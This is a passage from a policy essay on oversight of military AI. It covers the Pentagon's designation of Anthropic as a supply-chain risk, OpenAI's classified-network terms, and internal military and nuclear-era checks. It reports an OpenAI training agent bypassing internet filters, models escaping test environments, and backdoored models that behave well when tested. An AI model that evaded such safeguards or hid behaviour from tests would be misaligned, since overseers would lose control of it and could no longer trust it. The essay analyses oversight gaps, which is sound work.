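The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under a 2010 procurement law was illegal. That law concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not amount to either. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

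The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the 2–1 majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

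The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision was public by late November.

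The majority's reasoning matters beyond Anthropic because every company trains its models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Those remarks apply to any large language model. The government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so replacing Anthropic with another supplier would not make the military's AI more predictable.

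The Pentagon replaced Claude anyway. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. About 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the work on Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said in an interview on 20 November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

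The Pentagon was determined to leave Anthropic, but doing so took more than six months. A sudden withdrawal in the middle of a war would have been much more disruptive, which supports the case for section 2(c). Still, the Pentagon did leave, so Anthropic's refusal delayed it but did not prevent it from using frontier AI however it wanted.

### What a supplier can see and stop

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off on the Pentagon's networks even before NSPM-11. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic's role there ended when it delivered the model. After that, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what users typed. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company could enforce its two prohibitions only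 through a contract.

Anthropic also could not repair the model remotely. A deployed Claude model stays the same until it is replaced with a newly trained one, and the Pentagon runs its own tests before deciding when to do that. The government had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It offered no evidence of how the company could do so, and in court it backed away from the claim.

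The only restrictions that remained with Claude on a classified network were the refusals and habits Anthropic had trained into it, which the appeals court treated as a supply-chain risk. Section 2(c) therefore mostly formalizes the existing situation for models that the Pentagon or its contractors host. It changes more when the supplier hosts the model and could cut off access.

OpenAI says it has that kind of control. Its statement *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its models on classified networks: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The prohibitions on surveillance and weapons resemble those the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic, but the published contract language allows "all lawful purposes" and ties the limits to law and Pentagon policy.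 It restricts the model's independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or policy already requires a human.

OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when the contract was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about which version applies.

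OpenAI's statement describes several ways to enforce the limits on a classified network. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI operates the filters that check their use, and staff with security clearances take part. OpenAI could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. Amodei told his employees that this safety layer was "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival on the day the Pentagon dropped his own company.

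The filters give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had, if OpenAI operates them on the classified network. But a filter that can block a commander's request can prevent the use of a military system, and under section 2(c) no company should have the means to do that. The Pentagon could resolve the conflict by approving each change to the filters, but then OpenAI would no longer control them alone. Outsiders cannot tell what the parties decided, because parts of the contract remain secret.

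The other means of enforcement are weaker. Cleared staff can report a violation inside the company but not to the public, and they see only the work the Pentagon shows them. A lawsuit would be slow and would probably involve classified evidence. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working during a dispute. Prototype agreements like those of 2025 do not automatically include that clause, so OpenAI might be freer to stop work than an ordinary contractor.

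### When the company pauses and the military does not

A company might want to withdraw a model because it has found something wrong with it, not because it objects to how the military uses it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past filters meant to keep it off the internet and sent a query to an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards.

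The table shows what would probably happen if a company paused a model in this way because of a dangerous flaw while a copy was running on a classified network. It also shows how much of that prediction is based on published terms.

| Step | Likely outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops its own copies | It can do so alone | Published: OpenAI did this in September 2026 |
| The company warns the Pentagon | It probably would, but no public rule requires it | Inference |
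| The company checks the military copy | It cannot see how people use the copy | Published for Claude, inference for other models |
| The company switches the military copy off | It has no means to, and NSPM-11 forbids it to have any | Published for Claude and in NSPM-11 |
| The Pentagon switches the copy off | It can, but no public rule says when it must | Inference |
| The company supplies a repaired model | The Pentagon decides when to install it | Published for Claude and in NSPM-11 |
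| A civilian regulator orders a recall | The order would not reach the copy | Published law and inference |

The Pentagon would learn of a public pause from the news at the latest. It would need more detail to judge whether its own copy was dangerous, especially if the company had tuned that copy for military use. California's SB 53 requires the company to report critical safety incidents, but to the state's emergency office, which has no role on a classified network. If the flaw first appeared in military use, the Pentagon would have to tell the company. But a report of the failure might be secret, and the company would keep selling the same model to everyone else.

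NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and recovering from technical malfunctions, but its public text never uses the term again. The classified annex may contain a procedure for deciding when to shut a model down and whom to inform, but outsiders could not check whether officials followed it.

Switching off the copy would therefore be the Pentagon's decision. The policy of keeping several suppliers helps, because the decision would be easier if officials could move the work to another company's model. A commander in the middle of an operation might still prefer a flawed tool to none, particularly if the flaw had appeared only in a company's tests.

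A recall order is the least likely way to withdraw a model from military use. No US regulator has the power to recall an AI model, and a state that ordered the Pentagon to stop using one would face the federal government's immunity from state regulation. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But that order would bind the company, which has no access to a copy on an army's own network, and the army has no duties under the Act for purely military use.

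Congress could create a regulator with authority over the Pentagon. NSPM-11 would not prevent this, since section 2(c) names only commercial entities and adversaries, and a presidential memorandum cannot override a statute. The fact sheet is broader and says that "no entity, commercial or otherwise" should be able to disable a system without approval. An administration that held this view would probably oppose giving a civilian regulator that power.

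### A private veto or a lost safeguard

The Pentagon argues that a company's veto is dangerous in combat. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy, but the worry does not depend on that conversation, because an enemy might also learn to use any off switch that a supplier can reach from outside.

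Its other argument is about democracy. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he refused to provide Claude for uses he thought unsafe or contrary to democratic values.

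In October, 17 former national-security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, made the opposing case in a brief to the appeals court. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also warned that the government could lose access to some of the most capable models. If suppliers learn to remove safeguards before anyone asks, they may also weaken control of their models, because training a model to refuse harmful requests may overlap with training that keeps it under control.

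The democratic argument applies more strongly to limits on lawful uses than to technical defects. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide whether the army may use AI in a weapon, but they cannot make a responsible decision about a defect that nobody has told them about. Requiring suppliers to report serious flaws, and the Pentagon to either stop using the model or record its reasons for continuing, would leave the decision with officials. NSPM-11's public text contains neither requirement.

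Before delivery, a company can still refuse to train a military version or hand over a new model. This check has weakened as the Pentagon has added suppliers. If three suppliers each have a 50% chance of refusing a dangerous request and decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is only 12.5%. That chance would be nearer 50% if they all responded to the same evidence of danger, which is more likely when companies share what they find. A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act to force a company to deliver, as Hegseth threatened in February.

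## Oversight inside the military and intelligence services

If a supplier can't switch off a model on a classified network, the officials who run it have to notice and respond to problems themselves. The strongest argument for the exemptions is that these officials are constrained by the rules, testers, lawyers and inspectors within armies and intelligence agencies, and by the committees of Congress that control their money. If one of these checks could stop a dangerous training run, premise 3 would fail, because that check would serve the same purpose as civilian regulation.

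Most of the checks are meant to catch unlawful use, such as a strike on civilians, or unreliable performance, such as a targeting system that mistakes a bus for a tank. Failure in a critical attempt would instead mean losing control of the model, which could begin during training, before anyone uses it. The table shows when each US check first applies.

| Check | Earliest point at which it applies | What it examines |
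|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Before formal development of an autonomous weapon | Human judgement over force, reliability, safeguards |
| Responsible AI tenets | Start of an AI project | Governance, testing, monitoring, staff skills |
| Independent operational testing | Usually before full production of a weapon | Performance in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | During development or purchase of a weapon | Compliance with the law of armed conflict |
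| Inspectors general | Any time | Waste, misconduct, weak management |
| Congressional committees | Before a programme gets its money | Budgets, purposes, policy |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

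These requirements do address a kind of loss of control, and some of them apply early. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

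But only a weapon triggers the review. A general-purpose model that an agency trains to analyse intelligence is not a weapon, so the directive does not require a review of it, however capable it is. The directive also expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which matters because Yudkowsky expects breaking into other computers to be one of the ways a dangerous system escapes. If the Pentagon installed a frontier model in an armed drone, the reviewers could ask how the developer had trained it, but a commercial model would have finished its main training long before the review.

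NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026. In June, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemy manipulation (Gallego 2026). None of his six questions were about training models. No revised text appears to be public as of late November.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system. That would bring in language models that advise on targets, which the directive now covers only partly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing definitions instead. Under either proposal, the duty would still begin with a planned use in war, so neither would cover a laboratory that trained a very capable model without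 a weapon in mind.

### The Responsible AI tenets and the GAO review

The Pentagon's broader AI policy extends beyond weapons. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles. One, "governable", calls for people to be able to shut off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A 2021 memorandum added six Responsible AI tenets on governance, the trust of military users, care throughout a product's life, valid requirements, cooperation with others and a skilled workforce. Under the tenet on a product's life, staff should consider risks from the start of a project, which could include training. This tenet comes closest of all the Pentagon's general rules to covering a critical attempt.

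The tenets are not binding in the way a directive is. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the policy by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the review on 14 October 2026. The request came from the Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

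GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. These projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions.

- Six officials had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

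Most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage.

Ten responses are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all projects, at 95% confidence. GAO did not pick them at random, so the real uncertainty is greater. The survey does establish that the problems exist, because the officials who reported them had little reason to exaggerate.

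The six reports of risk are hard to treat as bad news, because the teams that reported none may not have looked for any. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, although a project in its first months might not have a monitoring plan yet.

The staffing figures are more reliable because they are counts. Only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026, which is fewer than one person for every hundred projects. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the policy's implementation plan were incomplete in April. The department-wide council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter.

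The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the division's staffing needs. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, eight days after publication. That is too soon to judge whether it will keep its promise, but it had already told GAO not to expect new staff.

In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was complaining about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement between offices rather than the alignment of AI systems. Either way, he seems unlikely to delay a promising training run because three people in the Responsible AI Division had doubts.

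None of the published survey answers is about how a model behaves during training, so an official could answer every question well while running a project that nobody had examined for loss of control.

### Testing

US law requires major weapons programmes to pass realistic operational tests before full production. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests independently of the people who buy the weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which describes a separate GAO report of June 2026. The number had risen to 45 by September.

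The office's list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes that skips many of the usual steps. GAO found that staff had more programmes each, often in fields they did not know well. The reorganisation also closed the unit that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. GAO did not find a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the reduced oversight.

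Restoring the office's staff would help it test weapons that contain AI, but perhaps not frontier models. Operational testers usually see a system when it is nearly finished, and a check on training would require involving them earlier. In December 2025, GAO found that the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted early involvement by testers (MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*).

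Testers would also need different tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that procedures built for conventional weapons offer little guidance on AI. A conventional guided weapon follows fixed rules, so a good set of trials reveals most of what it will do. A system that learned its behaviour from data may work well in temperate European terrain but badly in the tropics, and its performance can drift after deployment. More varied trials would catch much of this. They would be less likely to catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, like the models Hubinger and colleagues trained to write unsafe code only in certain years.

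Simmons-Edler and colleagues want closer oversight of military AI systems that both rely on modern AI methods with their own risks and contribute to decisions about lethal force. This would cover a chatbot that recommends targets, even if a human makes the final decision, but not a more capable laboratory model that nobody has yet connected to a weapon. Their proposal aims to address battlefield failures and the effects of military work on civilian research, and it would not change premise 3.

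A newer Pentagon rule does address AI that acts inside software projects. Since September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Teams must also record which models they used. These requirements would make it harder for an AI system to slip harmful changes into a weapon or network. The rule governs the software a model helps write, but does not require anyone to evaluate the model as it learns.

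Independent testing may also become harder to preserve. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then test systems that it also wanted to field. The armed services already have their own test organisations, so the change is smaller than it may seem, but it would make the central office that Hegseth cut more important.

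Nothing public shows that agencies use the standard test methods ordered in NSPM-11 on partly trained models.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to assess whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law of armed conflict. The duty covers its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews. Lawyers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether troops can aim it at military targets, and whether any treaty bans it.

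The law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit to military targets. If a lawyer conducting this review had good evidence that a model would escape human control, they could conclude that it was indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, while it was still in development. Military advantage would not change that conclusion.

A legal weapons review may miss a model that might resist control, for two reasons. The review covers only weapons and means of warfare, and a general-purpose model in training normally would not count as either. The reviewing lawyer also relies on engineers for evidence about what the model can do. If nobody has looked for signs that it might resist control, the file will contain none, and the model will pass.

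Pressure to decide quickly makes oversight harder. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order covers only counter-drone systems, and ten days may be plenty to review a radio jammer. A similar deadline for a frontier model would force lawyers to rely on whatever its developers chose to tell them.

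### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit their own departments and report to both the department's head and Congress. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) covered strategy, policy and buying at the Pentagon's AI office. The inspectors recommended publishing a plan with performance measures and cleaning up old guidance, and the Pentagon responded with an approved plan and a promise to revise its rules. These are sensible management reforms, but they did not involve examining a model for dangerous behaviour.

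The Pentagon inspector general's office could do such an examination, since its remit is broad, but the defence secretary may block an audit that touches sensitive operations or intelligence if he explains the decision to Congress. The office is also less independent than it was. In January 2025, Trump dismissed its head along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

Inspectors general may be most useful for premise 3 because they can hear complaints. A researcher at an intelligence agency who thought a secret training run was getting out of control could lawfully report it to an inspector general, and from there to the intelligence committees, without leaking anything. This would allow oversight of a model during training, which none of the routine audits provides. It works only if someone recognises the danger and is willing to risk their career to report it, and if the training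 run is slow enough for an office of auditors to respond.

### Congress

Congressional committees can act before training begins. A secret project usually needs money, and the appropriations committees have cleared members and staff who see classified budgets. Before starting a special access programme, which limits access more tightly than ordinary secret work, the Pentagon must by law notify the defence committees and wait 30 days. In the most sensitive cases, the defence secretary can restrict the details to the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. The law also requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence agencies' work, including significant failures and planned activities.

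The budget is a good check on pre-training but a poor one on post-training. A pre-training run on the scale of Grok 4 would be hard to hide from people who read the budget. Post-training can cost as little as DeepSeek's work on R1, and an agency could find that much money inside a programme that Congress had already approved.

Members of Congress who know about a project must also understand what to ask. In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adopting and experimenting with AI ahead of governing it. GAO has urged Congress to make the Pentagon specify which of its organisations is responsible for what in AI, because the department has not carried out GAO's earlier recommendation to do so. Overseers who can't establish who is in charge of a project will have trouble asking that person about loss of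 control.

Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The committee must write policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI, and for reducing its risks. No other military oversight provision since 2023 names the kind of system that a critical attempt would produce. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and closes at the end of that year.

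The committee could recommend that nobody train a model above some level without an outside evaluation, but the act does not give it power to inspect or stop a training run. The Pentagon officials on the committee are also responsible for keeping the armed forces ahead of their rivals. Another provision creates a team to assess the department's AI models in a standard way. That team could be well suited to testing partly trained models, if its leaders decided to look at models before the department uses them.

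### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who advised the Biden White House on national-security law, calls the difficulty of overseeing these agencies' use of AI "the double black box", also the title of her 2025 book. National-security agencies already make decisions out of public sight, and AI adds a system whose reasoning is hard to follow. Outsiders can't find out what an agency did, and insiders may be unable to explain why the system recommended it.

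One concern is whether decisions that military and intelligence agencies make with AI are lawful, competent and accountable. Suppose an agency uses a model to pick out suspected terrorists. A wrongly listed person doesn't know that a model was involved. A member of Congress might learn that, but the analyst who briefs her may be unable to say which features of the person's data affected the result. Disclosure is a familiar remedy for secrecy, and expert scrutiny is one for complexity, but secrecy limits how many experts can take part.

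Cleared members of Congress, inspectors general and agency lawyers see far more of the military's and intelligence services' secret work than newspapers do, so a lack of public information does not show a lack of oversight. Deeks herself places a good deal of hope in people inside the system. Her 2020 article *Secrecy Surrogates* describes how technology companies, allied governments and local authorities can also restrain secret work when the public can't, although the Pentagon's more recent treatment of a company that tried may discourage others.

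Internal oversight is weaker when the insiders also misunderstand the system. From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls under orders from a secret court. Each day it compared new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, and it told the court that every number on the list met a legal standard of suspicion. In early 2009 the government admitted that this was untrue. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers met the standard. According to an order Judge Reggie Walton issued that March, the agency explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system.

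The court had clearances, legal authority and regular reports, but the reports were wrong for more than two years. The program involved no AI, only a large database and staff who each knew part of it. The case also gives some support to the other side, because government lawyers found the error and told the judge, who still had time to impose new limits.

A check on a critical attempt can't rely on that delay. The developers of a frontier model understand its inner workings less well than the NSA's engineers understood their database, so an overseer may receive a confident but mistaken report even when the developers cooperate fully. Clearing more members of Congress would not fix this, but outside specialists might if they had clearances, ran their own tests and had access to the model during training. There is no public evidence that any US agency has given anyone that role for a model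 it trains itself.

### Incidents and the correction of errors

Secrecy can also slow learning from mistakes. Carlsmith's best hope for getting a critical try right is practice on weaker systems, and practice teaches more when many groups can compare failures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, so other developers could look for the same weakness. If an agency's model escaped a test environment on a classified network, the agency might have to report it as a security incident, but other developers would not hear about it unless someone decided to tell them.

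President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to hide errors. They may still classify an incident because an account of it would reveal what the model can do or which network it ran on. These reasons are often good, since a detailed description of a model's escape could help an enemy cause another. But even then, classification can keep a civilian laboratory from learning about a mistake it is about to repeat.

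Sharing within the government is also uneven. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI work left out classified activities, so anyone using it to find projects with a common flaw would have missed those. While the Responsible AI council was not meeting, officials from four parts of the department had trouble implementing ordinary projects that needed no special secrecy, and they thought more collaboration could have eased the problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) recommended that agencies, including the Pentagon, collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

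A classified channel for reporting AI incidents would solve part of the problem. Agencies could describe a failure to cleared staff at the main AI companies and release a version without the sensitive details to everyone else, much as the government already does with some software vulnerabilities. The companies would also need to warn the agencies about failures they find. Until such a channel exists, an agency that briefly lost control of a model could hold some of the best available evidence on how real models fail, while the civilian developers who most need that evidence go without it.

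## How nuclear, chemical and biological rules treat military work

Governments faced dangerous military work outside civilian rules long before AI. Their nuclear, chemical and biological programmes provide evidence on the premises that no other check takes the place of regulation (premise 3) and that nobody can design a regime that includes military work (premise 4).

### Weapons plants and the SL-1 reactor

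The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required commercial nuclear plants, but not the government's own, to get a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that also made the country's nuclear weapons. *42 USC 2140* exempts contractors who build or run facilities for the commission, as well as reactors that the Department of Defense makes, buys or uses. Current licensing rules, in eCFR's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, repeat the exemption for military reactors. Unlike Vought's exclusion for national security systems, this exemption clearly covers building the technology as well as using it.

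SL-1 was a small experimental reactor in the Idaho desert that the Army wanted as a model for power plants at remote bases. On the night of 3 January 1961, three military operators were reassembling the machinery that moved its control rods, which absorb neutrons to hold back the chain reaction. One of them pulled the central rod too far out. The power surged, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three. According to *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962*, engineers found the rod jammed about 20 inches out. Nobody has established whether the operator pulled it too far deliberately or whether it stuck and then came free.

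According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), the board investigating the SL-1 accident found that the contractor, Combustion Engineering, had kept running the reactor in substandard condition. The board also found that the AEC had not clearly decided which of its own staff had to keep checking the reactor's safety, and thought clearer duties might have prevented the accident. Officials had opposed adding supervisors to routine night shifts partly because they wanted to learn how a reactor ran with only military staff, according to the board's report as quoted in the online encyclopedia article *SL-1*.

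The exemption probably did not cause the accident on its own. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history, describes safety standards for both commercial and government reactors in those years as loose. The AEC also applied the lessons to both. It surveyed all 47 licensed reactors and said that no future design should allow a chain reaction to start when a single rod was moved. It ordered its low-power test facilities to write detailed procedures, and some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years. Other operators could learn from SL-1 because the AEC published what had happened. A manager of the recovery said he received about one call a month about the accident for more than twenty years.

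Safety rules for military and commercial nuclear plants diverged. Licensing forced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to write measurable standards for commercial plants and defend them in public hearings and in court. For the weapons plants, AEC staff wrote safety orders into contracts, but many contractors treated them as goals to meet eventually. The AEC could in theory cancel a contract, but it needed the same contractors to make the bombs.

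The consequences took decades to come out. Senate hearings in the 1980s revealed that Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, had leaked more than 230 tons of radioactive material into a river valley. Four reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina ran between 1979 and 1986 at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle. A 1966 report that called for major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years.

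After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Congress debated whether to put an outside regulator over the nuclear weapons plants. Some members wanted a body that could shut a plant down. Opponents warned that full regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, did not want the job. In 1988 Congress settled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts who can enter the plants, summon witnesses and publish recommendations. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation but may reject it. The U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* provisions also bar it from delaying construction and from reviewing the safety of the weapons themselves.

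Offenhauer found that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first twenty years. The Board commissioned that history, so its favourable tone is unsurprising, but the record of acceptance is easy to check. Advice may carry more weight when the recipient has to reply in public. But the Board began work in 1989, when the major production plants had already shut down for safety reasons and the Cold War was ending, so no secretary had to choose between its advice and a production target at the height of the arms race.

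### The exempt programme with a good record

Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear-propulsion programme, is more exempt than the weapons plants. Under the U.S. Code, it is outside the safety board's remit and is not covered by the Energy Department's worker-safety rules. Yet the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reports that the programme's ships have travelled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power and that its reactors have run for a combined 7,600 years.

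The programme wrote that account itself, but a serious release of radiation would have been hard to hide from the foreign ports its ships visit. Two of its submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with a total of 228 people aboard. The Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. If the programme has had no reactor accidents and the risk has stayed roughly constant, the accident rate is probably below one in 2,500 reactor-years (at 95% confidence).

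One office is responsible for the Navy's reactors from design to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run them. It also directly supervises the two laboratories that design the reactors, under an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code. At SL-1, by contrast, nobody was sure whose job it was to check. The Navy also relied on written standards early, and the AEC followed its lead when it wrote rules for commercial reactors. The Navy has better incentives too, since a submarine's crew lives a few metres from the reactor and more than 50 countries and territories admit US nuclear warships because they trust the programme's record.

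Naval Reactors is the strongest evidence against premise 3, because it shows that an exempt military body can regulate itself well. However, the Navy could learn from thousands of reactor-years of operation in which mistakes were small enough to correct. Nobody could build a similar record for critical attempts. It would take 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an attempt fails less than 10% of the time.

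### Submarine fuel outside international inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that tracks nuclear material. The treaty does not forbid other military uses, and some states wanted to keep the option of nuclear submarines. According to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, the IAEA committee that drafted the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore negotiated a clause for such uses. The clause, paragraph 14, lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty permits.

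Before safeguards on nuclear material can stop for military work, the state must tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also confirm that the material is not subject to a separate promise of peaceful use and that nobody will make it into a nuclear explosive. The state and the IAEA then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume, and how the state will report. While safeguards are stopped, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

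The IAEA has to agree to the timing and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, points out that the ban on making weapons still applies to the fuel, but the IAEA may be unable to verify that the state is obeying it. The paragraph removes only the safeguards "provided for in the agreement", so a state could still accept other checks, though the paragraph does not require any.

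For decades the clause was a theoretical problem. Germany and Japan did not need the clause because they developed nuclear propulsion for civilian ships. Philippe (2014) described concern about Brazil, which is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and Iran, which had declared an interest in naval reactors. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 on special procedures for its submarine fuel.

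AUKUS, a 2021 agreement under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, made the question more urgent because the reactors use weapons-grade uranium. *INFCIRC/1213*, a critical paper that the IAEA circulated to its members, claims that the project will involve 4 tonnes of this uranium, enough for 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each. It contrasts this with programmes that use low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. Circulating the paper does not mean that the IAEA endorses its claims. The three governments reply that Australia will receive sealed reactor units that need no refuelling, and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines.

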